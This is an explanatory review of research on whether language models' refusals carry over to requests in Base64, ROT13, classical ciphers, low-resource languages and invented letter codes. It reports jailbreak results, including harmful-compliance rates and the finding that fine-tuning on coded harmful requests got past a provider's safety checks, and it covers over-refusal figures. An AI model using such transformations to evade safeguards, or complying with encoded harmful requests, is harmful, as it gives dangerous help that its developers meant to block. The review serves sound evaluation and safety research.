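# Measuring whether refusal generalizes as far as comprehension when the form of a request changes

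## The question and where it came from

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer most requests and refuse some, such as a request for help with a burglary. Developers train them to refuse using mostly requests in plain text and common languages. Many models can also understand requests written in a cipher, an unusual script, or a low-resource language (one with little text in the data on which models learn), or shown as a picture of the words. A transformation is a rule that changes the form of a request and should preserve its meaning. The question is whether refusal generalizes to transformed requests as well as comprehension does. If it doesn't, a model will help with some requests that it would refuse in another form.

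### Two stages of training

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections after each mistake. Such a model learns from data instead of hand-written instructions, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, so nobody lists what it should be able to read. If the text includes enough Morse code or Hausa, the model gains some ability with it. Post-training follows and uses far fewer examples, which include answers to imitate, pairs of better and worse answers, and tasks with a reward for success. The model learns to follow instructions at this stage, and it also learns most of its refusals.

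The proportions are public for Olmo 3, a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI released all the training data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), post-training used 45 billion, which is less than 1% of the pretraining figure. In the first round of post-training for the Instruct version, three safety collections supply 110,295 of the 2,152,112 prompts, about 5%.

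The amount of safety training alone doesn't determine how far refusal generalizes, since a model might learn from English examples to refuse in every language it knows. The variety of the examples probably matters more, and *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. The researchers found that 81 to 87% of prompts in the English part of Olmo 3's post-training data, depending on the round, end in a command. They then trained two copies of a small base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on nearly the same data, except that one copy saw harmful requests only as commands and the other saw them in several grammatical forms. They gave each copy 100 harmful requests phrased as conditional sentences, with ten attempts per request. The first copy gave harmful help at least once on 85% of the requests, and the second on 8%. When the requests were plain commands, the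 second copy gave harmful help on 23% and the first on none. The researchers suspect that this was because the second copy had seen fewer commands among its safety examples.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment*, which describes a later training method, attributes some safety failures to models usually having to infer the desired behaviour from labelled examples. A model can easily infer a narrower rule than its developers intended. The later method teaches the written safety policy directly. None of this proves that post-training changes only a model's style. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites evidence from selected models that is compatible with that view, but no proof of it.

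### Mismatched generalization

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) named the hypothesis "mismatched generalization" in *Jailbroken*. They argued that pretraining uses a larger and more diverse body of data than safety training, so a model has abilities that safety training never covered. When a harmful request relies on one of those abilities, the model can carry it out but has not been trained to refuse it in that form.

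Wei and colleagues' clearest example was Base64, an encoding that software uses to carry files as ordinary letters and digits, and that anyone can reverse without a key. They took 32 harmful prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and gave them to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 under about 30 treatments, including one that left the prompt unchanged. They labelled each response by hand as a refusal, as harmful and on topic, or as unclear. For each treatment, they also ran one harmless control prompt, a question about a mythical creature whose correct answer is "unicorn". A model that answered it correctly could presumably handle the treatment.

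| Model and treatment | Harmful help | Refusal | Unclear | Harmless control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain text | 3% | 94% | 3% | correct |
| GPT-4, Base64 question and answer | 34% | 66% | 0% | correct |
| GPT-4, Base64 question only | 9% | 88% | 3% | correct |
| GPT-4, ROT13 | 16% | 22% | 62% | correct |
| Claude v1.3, plain text | 0% | 100% | 0% | correct |
| Claude v1.3, Base64 question and answer | 38% | 56% | 6% | failed |
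| Claude v1.3, Base64 question only | 0% | 97% | 3% | correct |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, plain text | 3% | 97% | 0% | correct |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Base64 question and answer | 3% | 6% | 91% | failed |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Base64 question only | 0% | 53% | 47% | failed |

GPT-4 gave one harmful answer to requests in plain text and eleven to requests in Base64. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, gave one in each format, and nearly all its other answers in the full Base64 test were unclear. Its inability to read the encoding kept it from giving more harmful answers. Wei and colleagues concluded that a more capable model can have more ways to fail. They expected later models to master transformations that GPT-4 could not reliably follow, such as ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. They argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

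The numbers support this less clearly than the summary suggests, because the 34% comes from a test that changed the form of both the question and the answer. When only the question was in Base64, GPT-4 gave three harmful answers, compared with one when it was in plain text, and Claude gave none. Wei and colleagues report that combining the two changes was by far the most effective. They also note that encoding the answer helps by itself, because what the model has already written affects what it writes next, so part of the effect has little to do with how the model reads the question.

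The control was also unreliable. It was a single harmless question, and a model's answer to it didn't always show whether the model could read other prompts in the same encoding. GPT-4 found the unicorn in ROT13, yet 20 of its 32 responses to harmful prompts in that cipher were unclear. In one of the published ROT13 examples, the question was about unlicensed guns and the reply listed websites for fonts. Claude failed the control in the full Base64 test but still gave harmful help with twelve prompts, so it could evidently read them. Wei and colleagues also could not inspect the training data of any of these models, and they describe their confirmation of the hypothesis as indirect.

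Three years on, the failure occurs in some models and is nearly absent in others. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) made translations of 200 harmful English prompts across 60 languages. Olmo 3.1 32B gave harmful answers to none of the English originals and 13.7% of the translations. Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-OSS 20B, two other open models, stayed at or below 0.5% in both conditions. Llama 3.3 70B's rate fell from 13.0% in English to 5.3% in translation. Such a drop could come from firmer refusals or poorer comprehension, and the share of harmful answers is not enough to determine which.

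### What a refusal rate leaves open

The following table classifies every response to a transformed prompt by whether the model understood the request, whether it refused, and whether the request was harmful.

| | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Understood and refused | Refusal carries over to the new form | Over-refusal |
| Understood and not refused | Harmful compliance, if the response gives substantive help | Ordinary help |
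| Not understood and refused | Looks safe, for the wrong reason | Looks like over-refusal |
| Not understood and not refused | Unclear output | Unclear output |

Mismatched generalization predicts that a model will understand some harmful requests but not refuse them. The refusal rate, the share of prompts that a model declines to answer, combines prompts the model understood with prompts it didn't. A high refusal rate on harmful prompts may therefore come from a model that understands them and declines, or from one that understands none of them and declines anyway.

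The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says new AI safety approach may apply to AGI* reproduces an example in which OpenAI's o1 decodes a message in its reasoning, recognizes a request about illegal payment methods, and declines. GPT-4 could already do this in 2023. Wei and colleagues printed a response in which it writes out a Base64 question about money laundering in plain English and then refuses to answer.

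A model can score well on refusal in a form it can barely use. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) tested five versions of one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, on 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, a West African language with more than 200 million speakers. All five scored a refusal rate of 100%. But in the version without any Hausa training, 96.2% of the responses counted as refusals were of low linguistic quality, and many did not engage with the prompt at all. That version may have produced no harmful answers because it could not reliably write Hausa. The scoring also raised the refusal rate, because the judge could only label responses to harmful prompts as safe or unsafe, and incoherent text counted as safe.

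Claude v1.3 shows the third possibility, a model that refuses everything put to it in a given form. Under one popular role-play prompt, it refused all 32 harmful requests, but it also refused the harmless question about the unicorn. Milder versions are common. One of the Hausa models, which Lemofouet and colleagues had trained on 3,000 human-corrected examples, refused 40.5% of harmless prompts along with all the harmful ones. GPT-OSS, which was hard to mislead in the translation tests, refused 31.8% of the harmless counterparts. That figure may be too high, because human raters accepted only 65% of the harmless labels they checked in Neuwinger and colleagues' data.

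An experiment can separate these cases by putting harmless prompts through the same transformation, as a benign arm beside the harmful arm. The harm gap is the refusal rate on the harmful arm minus the rate on matched harmless prompts. The experiment also needs to measure comprehension on the harmless prompts, by checking whether the model can decode them, answer questions in them, or give useful help. The untrained Hausa model refused only 9.6% of harmless prompts, fewer than any of the trained versions, so subtraction alone would rank it first of the five, but its helpfulness score on those prompts was 0.256 out of 1. The two refusal rates are therefore not enough to compute the capability-safety gap, which is the loss of safe behaviour beyond what lost comprehension explains.

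### Pressure from the wording

Wei and colleagues described a second failure, which they called competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. In one test, the researchers added rules about phrasing that made a refusal awkward. GPT-4 gave harmful help with 25% of the requests under these rules, and with none when the researchers reversed them. The prompt stayed in plain English, so the model's ability to understand the requests was not in doubt.

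Many attacks exploit both failures at once. The strongest single treatment in the 2023 study combined Base64 with several kinds of pressure from wording, and it got harmful help from GPT-4 on 94% of prompts. That figure is evidence of a weak model, but it is nearly useless for finding out whether refusal generalizes, because nobody can tell how much the encoding contributed. A clean test of a transformation keeps the surrounding instructions the same in both forms.

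### Judges and numbers

A person can judge which responses are refusals, but when there are thousands of responses, the judge is usually another language model. Searching for stock refusal phrases works badly. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that a phrase detector missed most soft refusals and most of the unsafe responses. Its main judge, a Claude model, answered separate questions about refusal and about unsafe help. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) used two judge models from different developers and sorted responses into three categories, because many responses give partial help or begin with a warning and then help.

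Judges agree more often on whether a response is a refusal than on whether it is harmful compliance. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three additional judges matched the main one on 94 to 95% of refusal labels and on 85 to 91% of labels for harmful compliance, although the two comparisons used different sets of responses. Human labellers also find compliance hard to judge. *MUSE* (2026) reports that their agreement on full compliance was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Subtracting a refusal rate from 100 can also overstate full compliance. In the same work, GPT-4o refused 71% of harmful requests in image form, and none of its other valid responses was full compliance. A judge's errors can also be mostly in one direction. Klerings and colleagues checked their judge against human labels on 120 responses and found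 ten disagreements, in nine of which the judge had marked a refusal where the human saw compliance.

The difference between two percentages is measured in percentage points, so GPT-4 rose 31 points when it went from 3% to 34%. A confidence interval is the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a sample, and small samples make it wide. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example in which a rate of 50% on 164 questions has a standard error of 4 points, so the 95% interval extends about 8 points either way. The 2023 study used only 32 prompts, so GPT-4's 34% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 18% to 50%.

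A paired comparison reduces the uncertainty without requiring more data. The experimenter gives the model each prompt in both forms and measures the change for each prompt, which removes the variation between easy and hard prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for comparing two models on the same questions, and the same reasoning applies to comparing one model across two forms. Ten paraphrases of one request are still not ten independent requests, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates the error by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases.

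## Testing comprehension: classical ciphers and questions with known answers

The most direct way to test whether a model can read a cipher is to give it a text in that cipher and ask for the original. A program can then score the answer by comparing it with the original letter by letter. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) did this with both harmless and harmful texts. It treated lower accuracy on the harmful texts as a sign of refusal, an interpretation that is harder to defend than the accuracy figures.

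### Nine ciphers and three scores

The 78 harmless texts included short sentences, passages of about 300 characters, lines of Shakespeare, and writing from nine fields such as medicine and law. The 200 harmful texts came from JailbreakBench, a public set of prompts for testing refusals. Half were instructions, and half were the opening lines of answers complying with such instructions. Maskey and colleagues encrypted every text with each of nine methods and gave the results to five models. Each prompt presented the task as codebreaking, listed the possible methods, and included one solved example of each.

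The models had to decode the text but did not have to act on it. Decoding a harmful instruction gives users only an instruction they already have, so Maskey and colleagues count refusing to decode it as over-refusal.

They scored each answer in three ways. Exact match is 1 if the answer is identical to the original and 0 otherwise. BLEU, a score from research on machine translation, measures how many short runs of words the answer shares with the original. In its standard form, it takes the share of single words in the answer that also occur in the original, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It also penalizes answers that are too short. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Maskey and colleagues print a formula for the distance,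 in which 0 is perfect, but their results treat 1 as perfect, so they evidently report the similarity:

edit similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

Suppose the original is "The library opens at nine on Monday morning" and the model writes "five" instead of "nine". Exact match is 0, BLEU is 0.50 and edit similarity is 0.95. Exact match gives no credit for the seven correct words, while edit similarity is almost perfect even though a visitor would get the wrong opening time.

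Exact match sometimes understated comprehension, and edit similarity sometimes overstated it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0 for exact match on a Shakespeare passage it had clearly deciphered, because it added two words at the start. Gemini 1.5 Pro turned a sentence about the discovery of CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing tool, into one about the construction of "blue box9", but still scored 0.70 for edit similarity. A similar mistake in a harmful request could remove the word that makes the request harmful.

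Even wrong answers get an edit similarity well above 0, because any two English sentences share some letters in the same order. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (Maskey, Zhu and Naseem, 2025), a companion study with 501 harmless texts per cipher, reports that random guesses score about 0.19.

### What the models could read

The table gives exact match, then edit similarity, on harmless texts for the four simplest methods. Caesar shifts every letter by the same number of places, Atbash reverses the alphabet, and Bacon's cipher replaces each letter with a group of five A's and B's.

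| Model | Caesar | Atbash | Morse | Bacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 / 1.00 | 0.17 / 0.66 | 0.86 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.19 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.58 / 0.93 | 0.28 / 0.68 | 0.56 / 0.83 | 0.00 / 0.18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.04 / 0.46 | 0.01 / 0.25 | 0.00 / 0.24 | 0.00 / 0.20 |
| Mistral Large | 0.08 / 0.28 | 0.00 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.57 | 0.00 / 0.17 |

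Claude could read three of the four. GPT-4o could read Caesar and Morse, and it recovered much of the Atbash text but did not often get a whole sentence right. Gemini and Mistral Large could read very little. The other five methods were Rail Fence, which rearranges the letters, Vigenère and Playfair, which depend on a keyword, and the modern systems RSA and AES. No model in the companion study decoded more than 3% of the texts exactly with any of these five methods. Failure was inevitable for AES because nobody can read it without the key, which the prompts did not supply.

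Maskey and colleagues conclude that models can decode only the methods that appear in their pretraining data. The contrast between Morse and Bacon supports this conclusion. Both use several symbols per letter, and GPT-4's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, produces about seven times as many tokens for Morse as for plain text and about eight times as many for Bacon. Yet Claude decoded 95% of the Morse texts and 1% of the Bacon texts, so the extra length can't be the main obstacle. Familiarity is a plausible explanation, but the developers don't publish the training data that would confirm it.

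Familiarity may also matter less for models that reason in writing before they answer, because they can work through a substitution one letter at a time even if they have rarely seen the cipher. In the companion study, OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model of this kind, decoded 88% of the Atbash texts exactly, compared with 17% for GPT-4o, but it decoded none of the Bacon texts.

The prompt affects the score too. GPT-4o decoded 66% of the Caesar texts without solved examples and 90% with them. If the comprehension test includes examples and the refusal test doesn't, the experimenter will overestimate what the model understood in the refusal test.

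### The fall on harmful text

Claude's exact-match score, averaged over the four methods in the table, fell from 0.71 on harmless texts to 0.46 on harmful instructions. GPT-4o's fell from 0.48 to 0.42, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.36 to 0.19. Maskey and colleagues subtract the score on harmful instructions from the score on harmless texts and interpret a large positive difference as refusal. They conclude that safety training leads most models to avoid harmful instructions even when they are enciphered.

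Claude's average understates the change because it includes the Bacon cipher, which Claude couldn't read in either condition. On the three ciphers it could read, its exact-match score fell from 0.95 to 0.61. With 100 harmful instructions per cipher, that drop is too large to be due to chance.

Refusal might explain low exact-match scores, but Maskey and colleagues inferred the refusals from the scores rather than counting them. A model also fails an exact match when it gets one word wrong. The other two scores help distinguish these cases. A refusal should lower all three scores because it has almost nothing in common with the original text, whereas one wrong word reduces exact match to 0 but leaves edit similarity high.

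The last column of the next table shows what Claude would have scored if it had refused 35% of the harmful instructions and decoded the rest as well as it decoded harmless text. The calculation gives each refusal 0 for exact match and BLEU, and 0.19 for edit similarity.

| Cipher and score | Harmless texts | Harmful instructions | Expected with 35% refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar, exact match | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
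| Caesar, BLEU | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Caesar, edit similarity | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Morse, exact match | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Morse, BLEU | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Morse, edit similarity | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Atbash, exact match | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Atbash, BLEU | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Atbash, edit similarity | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

Refusals explain the Caesar and Morse results very well, and Claude probably did refuse to decode about a third of the harmful instructions in those ciphers. In Atbash, a BLEU score of 0.89 allows for refusals on at most about 9% of the instructions, so most of the fall in exact match must come from small errors. It is unclear why Claude would refuse so much less often in Atbash.

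Refusal explains the other models' scores less well, so the evidence for over-refusal is limited to one model and two ciphers. GPT-4o mini's exact match on Caesar fell by almost half, from 0.58 to 0.30, but its edit similarity only fell from 0.93 to 0.92. On Morse, its exact match fell from 0.56 to 0.37 while its edit similarity rose from 0.83 to 0.89. GPT-4o mini could not have produced these scores if it had refused a large share of the texts. GPT-4o decoded 86% of both the harmful instructions and the harmless texts in Morse. Gemini and Mistral Large could read too little for their scores to show anything about refusal.

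Maskey and colleagues give an example of what they call a short refusal, in which the output has "boom" where the original has "bomb". The model may have avoided the word on purpose. But GPT-4o mini also wrote "patience" for "patients" in a sentence about blood pressure, which was clearly not a refusal.

They also compare harmful instructions with the opening lines of harmful answers, and conclude that each model's safety training favours suppressing one or the other. Claude's exact match fell by 0.25 on the instructions and 0.20 on the answers. GPT-4o mini's fell by 0.17 and 0.18, a difference far too small to show a preference. An opening line that only announces an answer also contains little that a model would need to suppress.

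### Ability and willingness in one number

One defence that Maskey and colleagues tested shows how refusal can lower a decoding score. They had GPT-4o check its own output and blocked anything it classed as harmful. On the Caesar cipher, exact match for harmful instructions fell from 0.76 to 0.10 and edit similarity from 0.97 to 0.24, close to the level of random guessing. Exact match for harmless texts was 0.94. GPT-4o could read the cipher as well as before, but anyone who saw only the 0.10 would conclude that it barely could.

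Decoding accuracy on harmful text is a product of two things:

exact match = (1 − share refused) × (share of the remaining texts decoded exactly)

A score of 0.64 could come either from a model that refuses nothing and decodes 64% of the texts or from one that refuses 35% and decodes nearly all the others.

This matters when an experimenter wants to know how often a model complies with requests it has understood. If the experimenter discards every harmful prompt that the model did not write out in decoded form, the model looks more compliant than it is. The model understood some of those prompts but declined to repeat them, and it might well have refused to act on them too.

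Researchers should measure comprehension on harmless text that resembles the harmful text in other respects. The texts in this study differed in more than harm. In the companion benchmark, GPT-4o decoded 34% of famous quotations exactly but only 16% of social media posts, averaged across ciphers and without solved examples. A model can complete a familiar quotation after recovering a few words, so part of its score reflects memory. Shakespearean style lowered exact match by 0.16 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for GPT-4o mini. Differences of this size could explain the entire fall Maskey and colleagues found for the two GPT models. Claude's accuracy varied much less, from 0.35 to 0.40 across the nine fields, so the type of text is a poor explanation for its larger fall.

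The number of harmless texts is also uncertain. The harmless scores for these four ciphers match those in the companion study in every cell, so they may come from its 501 texts rather than the 78.

When the texts are matched, a model's accuracy at decoding harmless text appears to be a good substitute for its accuracy at decoding harmful text. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* that the two accuracies were within 0.02 of each other in 15 of 16 comparisons. They also found that an exact-match rule had counted some nearly verbatim answers as failures.

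### Teaching a model to refuse mathematics

Decoding a request shows that a model can recover its words, but not that it can do what the request asks. Some experiments test this more directly with questions that have known answers, such as standard benchmark questions posed in a newly taught code. Others check how helpfully a model responds to harmless requests in a low-resource language. Researchers can rarely mark answers to harmful requests as right or wrong, so they usually measure refusal and correctness on different prompts.

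In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse questions that are easy to mark. They wanted to know whether a model still gives good answers after someone evades its safeguards. They used 1,000 school mathematics problems, 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions from a test of biosecurity knowledge, and some harder competition mathematics problems.

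They made the models refuse in two main ways. They either put a standing instruction not to answer questions on the subject in the system prompt, which comes before the user's message, or fine-tuned (further trained) the models on questions paired with refusals. Llama 3.1 70B refused 99.6% of the school problems under the system prompt and 95.5% after fine-tuning. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B refused 69.5% and 95.1%, respectively.

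Teaching a model to refuse mathematics might damage it in other ways, so Nikolić and colleagues also tested the 8B model on questions from the humanities and social sciences. It scored 83.6% before the fine-tuning and 84.6% after. The researchers could therefore use the original model's accuracy in mathematics to estimate the ability the refusing model still had.

Their measure compares this original accuracy with accuracy on the questions that the refusing model does answer:

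relative loss = (original accuracy − accuracy on answered questions) ÷ original accuracy

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school problems. Suppose that after some change of form the refusing version answers 40% of them and gets 75% of those right. The relative loss in accuracy on the problems it answers is (93.9 − 75) ÷ 93.9, or about 20%. It correctly answers 40% × 75% = 30% of all the problems. With separate figures for the share answered and the accuracy, a drop in correct answers can be divided between refusal and lost ability, which was impossible with the decoding scores on harmful text.

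The separation isn't perfect. A model might answer only the easier questions, which would make its loss look small. The definition of an answered question is also unclear. Nikolić and colleagues describe a success as a correct answer in the required format, but accuracy among successes would then always be 100%, so the formula must count any answer in that format, whether or not it is correct. Incoherent or badly formatted replies presumably count as unanswered, along with refusals.

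The largest loss to expect also differs between biology and mathematics. The biology questions have four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B originally scored 79.2% in biology, so if it could only guess after the change, we would expect it to lose only about 68% of that accuracy. In mathematics, where lucky guesses are rare, the loss can approach 100%.

### Bombs and unicorns

A third version of the experiment used refusals that a model already had. The researchers created a set called EvilMath by asking GPT-4o to rewrite school problems around harmful subjects while keeping the numbers and logic the same. For example, a problem about apples might become one about bombs. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of the problems.

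A model might later answer one of these problems wrongly because GPT-4o garbled it when rewriting it, or because the strange subject confused the model, rather than because the model's safeguards were evaded. Nikolić and colleagues therefore made UnicornMath, a harmless counterpart with problems about equally unlikely things, such as mythical creatures and magic potions. They kept an EvilMath problem only if the model could solve its UnicornMath version.

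Llama 3.1 405B solved 95.1% of the original school problems but only 52.0% of UnicornMath, and Claude 3.5 Haiku solved 56.5% of UnicornMath. Rewriting the problems greatly reduced accuracy even when nothing in them was harmful and there was no refusal to evade. Without this control, the drop would have looked like an effect of the evasion.

Keeping only the problems that a model has solved can produce a small drop in accuracy even if nothing has changed, because the model may have solved some of them by luck and may fail them the next time. Running the harmless version twice would show how large this effect is.

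### Translation into Chinese, Serbian and Swahili

Nikolić and colleagues tested translation, among other changes, using Chinese, Serbian and Swahili to represent languages with large, medium and small amounts of training text. With a system prompt instructing it to refuse, Llama 3.1 70B lost more than 40% of its accuracy on the hardest level of competition mathematics when the problems were translated. It originally solved 44.5% of these problems in English, so it must have solved fewer than 27% of those it answered in translation. The reported loss isn't broken down by language, so it can't show whether accuracy fell more in Swahili than in Chinese. The loss didn't clearly increase as the problems became harder.

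The most natural explanation is that the model understands and reasons less well in some of these languages. The translations may also have contained errors. This experiment has no control like UnicornMath, because its baseline is the original model answering in English. Giving the translated problems to the original model, which has no instruction to refuse them, would have shown how much translation alone reduced accuracy.

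Even so, the result shows that a model can stop refusing while losing much of its ability. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B gave fewer harmful answers when they translated the prompts, and a related model's large loss in mathematics makes poorer comprehension a credible part of the explanation. The evidence isn't conclusive, because competition problems require exact reasoning that many harmful requests don't.

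This design is more useful for measuring what happens to ability than for predicting how far refusals from real safety training will generalize. A taught refusal such as "Do not answer mathematics questions" is a simple rule about a subject that is easy to recognize in any language, if only from the numerals. Harm may be much harder for a model to recognize in an unfamiliar language.

### Newer models lose less

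The models in both studies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, all date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can read. Nikolić and colleagues found no sign that more capable models lose less accuracy. Across the methods they tested, Llama 3.1 405B generally lost about as much as the 8B and 70B versions. Newer results suggest that capability does help. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 methods of evading safeguards and measured an average accuracy loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort.

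Stronger models therefore have less of the accidental protection that GPT-3.5 Turbo had in Base64. If two models are equally capable on ordinary requests and refuse equally often when requests take an unusual form, the one that loses less accuracy in that form will give more correct help with the requests it fails to refuse.

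## Letter-substitution codes taught to the model

Maskey and colleagues tested models on old ciphers, some of which the models had learned far better than others from training data that outsiders can't inspect. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, avoided this problem by inventing a code and teaching it to models. They could then measure comprehension and refusal starting from when a model couldn't read the code at all. They conclude that accuracy mostly carries over to the code but refusal does so much less well. Their results support this for the models they taught, but the largest figures come from lessons that included harmful requests with compliant answers.

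### The code and the lessons

The code had to be reversible by a fixed rule, so that a program could recover the original text, and it had to preserve the meaning that a task depends on. It also had to take the text outside the ordinary variation of natural language, so that pretraining was unlikely to have covered it. In the main experiments, the code replaced each letter of the alphabet with one fixed letter. The researchers first put all text in lower case, because the code doesn't record capitals, and left numerals unchanged.

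They taught the code to GPT-4.1 mini and four small open models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B) by fine-tuning them on coded questions and answers. For Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet, they used in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. These prompts contained about 10,000 tokens of coded examples.

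The harmless examples came from public collections of exam questions, mathematics problems and general instructions. In the main runs, a tenth of the material was harmful requests from a public set called AdvBench, with answers that complied. In fine-tuning, the model learned to write out harmless coded questions in plain English before answering in code, but to answer harmful ones in code immediately.

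### Four quantities

Li and colleagues measure a model's utility and alignment failure in both the original and the transformed text. Utility is the model's accuracy on 100 questions from each of three standard tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice school science) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Alignment failure is the share of 100 AdvBench requests, not used in the lessons, to which the model gives a harmful answer.

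| | Original text | Coded text |
|---|---|---|
| Utility (accuracy) | U_o | U_t |
| Alignment failure (harmful compliance) | A_o | A_t |

They then compare two changes:

change in accuracy = U_t − U_o

change in harmful compliance = A_t − A_o

A point of accuracy and a point of harmful compliance are different things, so this comparison can only be rough.

A program first converts the request and the coded answer back to English, leaving unchanged any part the model wrote in plain English. Two judge models, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, then rate the answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the answer counts as harmful if both rate it 3 or higher. This threshold is fairly low because vague or only ambiguously harmful answers can receive a 3.

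The low threshold seems to have had little effect on the results for GPT-4.1 mini. A human annotator labelled 300 of its coded answers and agreed with the judges on 93.3% of them. The judges found harmful help in 70.3% of the answers and the annotator in 67.7%. However, 200 of the 300 requests were rewordings of the other 100, and the annotator didn't check other models or plain-text answers.

The accuracy score is stricter for fine-tuned models. A correct answer to a coded question counts only if the model first restated the question correctly.

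### What changed after the lessons

Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B scored 0% on all three coded tests and gave harmful answers to 0% of the coded requests. It couldn't read the code, and a lucky guess didn't count unless the model also restated the question. During fine-tuning, its accuracy in code rose quickly towards its accuracy in plain text. It also gave harmful answers to a steeply rising share of coded requests, while that share stayed low for plain-text requests.

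The following results are from the headline runs. The last column gives the absolute difference, in percentage points, between plain and coded accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and GSM8K.

| Model | Harmful help, plain | Harmful help, coded | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.3% | 74.3% | 9.7 / 1.0 / 5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.3% | 43.0% | 7.3 / 0.0 / 2.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.0% | 12.0% | larger on MMLU than on the other two |
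| Llama 3 8B | 3.7% | 67.7% | 2.0 / 15.0 / 1.0 |

GPT-4.1 mini's harmful compliance rose by 61 points, while its accuracy changed by less than 10 points on each test. The safety checks in OpenAI's fine-tuning service didn't prevent this. Claude's increase was much smaller, and with 100 requests, its 12% rate is compatible with a true rate of roughly 7% to 20%.

After fine-tuning, Llama was more accurate in code than in plain text in every comparison. On ARC, it answered 72.3% of the questions correctly in code and 57.3% in plain text. But it had scored 84.3% in plain text before fine-tuning, so the training had made it considerably worse at ordinary questions. Comparing coded with plain accuracy after fine-tuning doesn't show this loss.

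Two of the open models were exceptions. Mistral 7B gave harmful answers to 80.3% of requests in plain text and 78.0% in code, so it refused too little in plain text for the code to make much difference. Qwen2.5 7B's harmful compliance rose from 3.7% to 67.0%, much like Llama's, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell more. The code probably interfered with Qwen's mathematics more than its reading, because the model followed harmless coded instructions almost as often as plain ones.

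The evidence about harmless instructions comes from an additional experiment on the four fine-tuned models that refused in plain text. Li and colleagues rewrote each of the 100 AdvBench requests as a harmless one with the same subject, structure and approximate length. For example, a request for an article on trafficking endangered species became a request for one on protecting them. The models' success on these harmless requests was only 0.7 to 4.4 points lower in code than in plain text.

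| Model | Harmless requests followed, plain | Harmless requests followed, coded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 91.7% | 87.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 89.3% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.3% | 83.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.0% | 98.3% |

This is a better measure of comprehension than exam accuracy, because the harmless requests closely resemble the harmful ones. It also gives some information about refusals of harmless requests, which the main experiment didn't count. The researchers counted refusals, irrelevant answers and gibberish together as failures, so GPT-4.1 mini refused at most 1.7% of the harmless requests and Qwen at most 16.3%. They didn't run this test on Gemini or Claude.

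The increase also occurred with other codes and in a larger model. Llama 3 8B's harmful compliance rose from 4.7% to 73.3% with a code that replaces each letter with a pair of letters, and from 11.0% to 66.7% with one that uses replacements of varying length. Llama 3 70B's harmful compliance rose from 2% to 63% with the original code, and its accuracy changed by no more than 3 points on any test.

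The size of the increase depended on the type of request. On HarmBench, a broader set of harmful requests, GPT-4.1 mini's rate rose from 20% to 67%, but Gemini's rose only from 1% to 23%. When the harmful requests were spread over three turns, Llama 3 8B's rate was 13.3% in plain text and 18.7% in code, a far smaller difference than for single requests.

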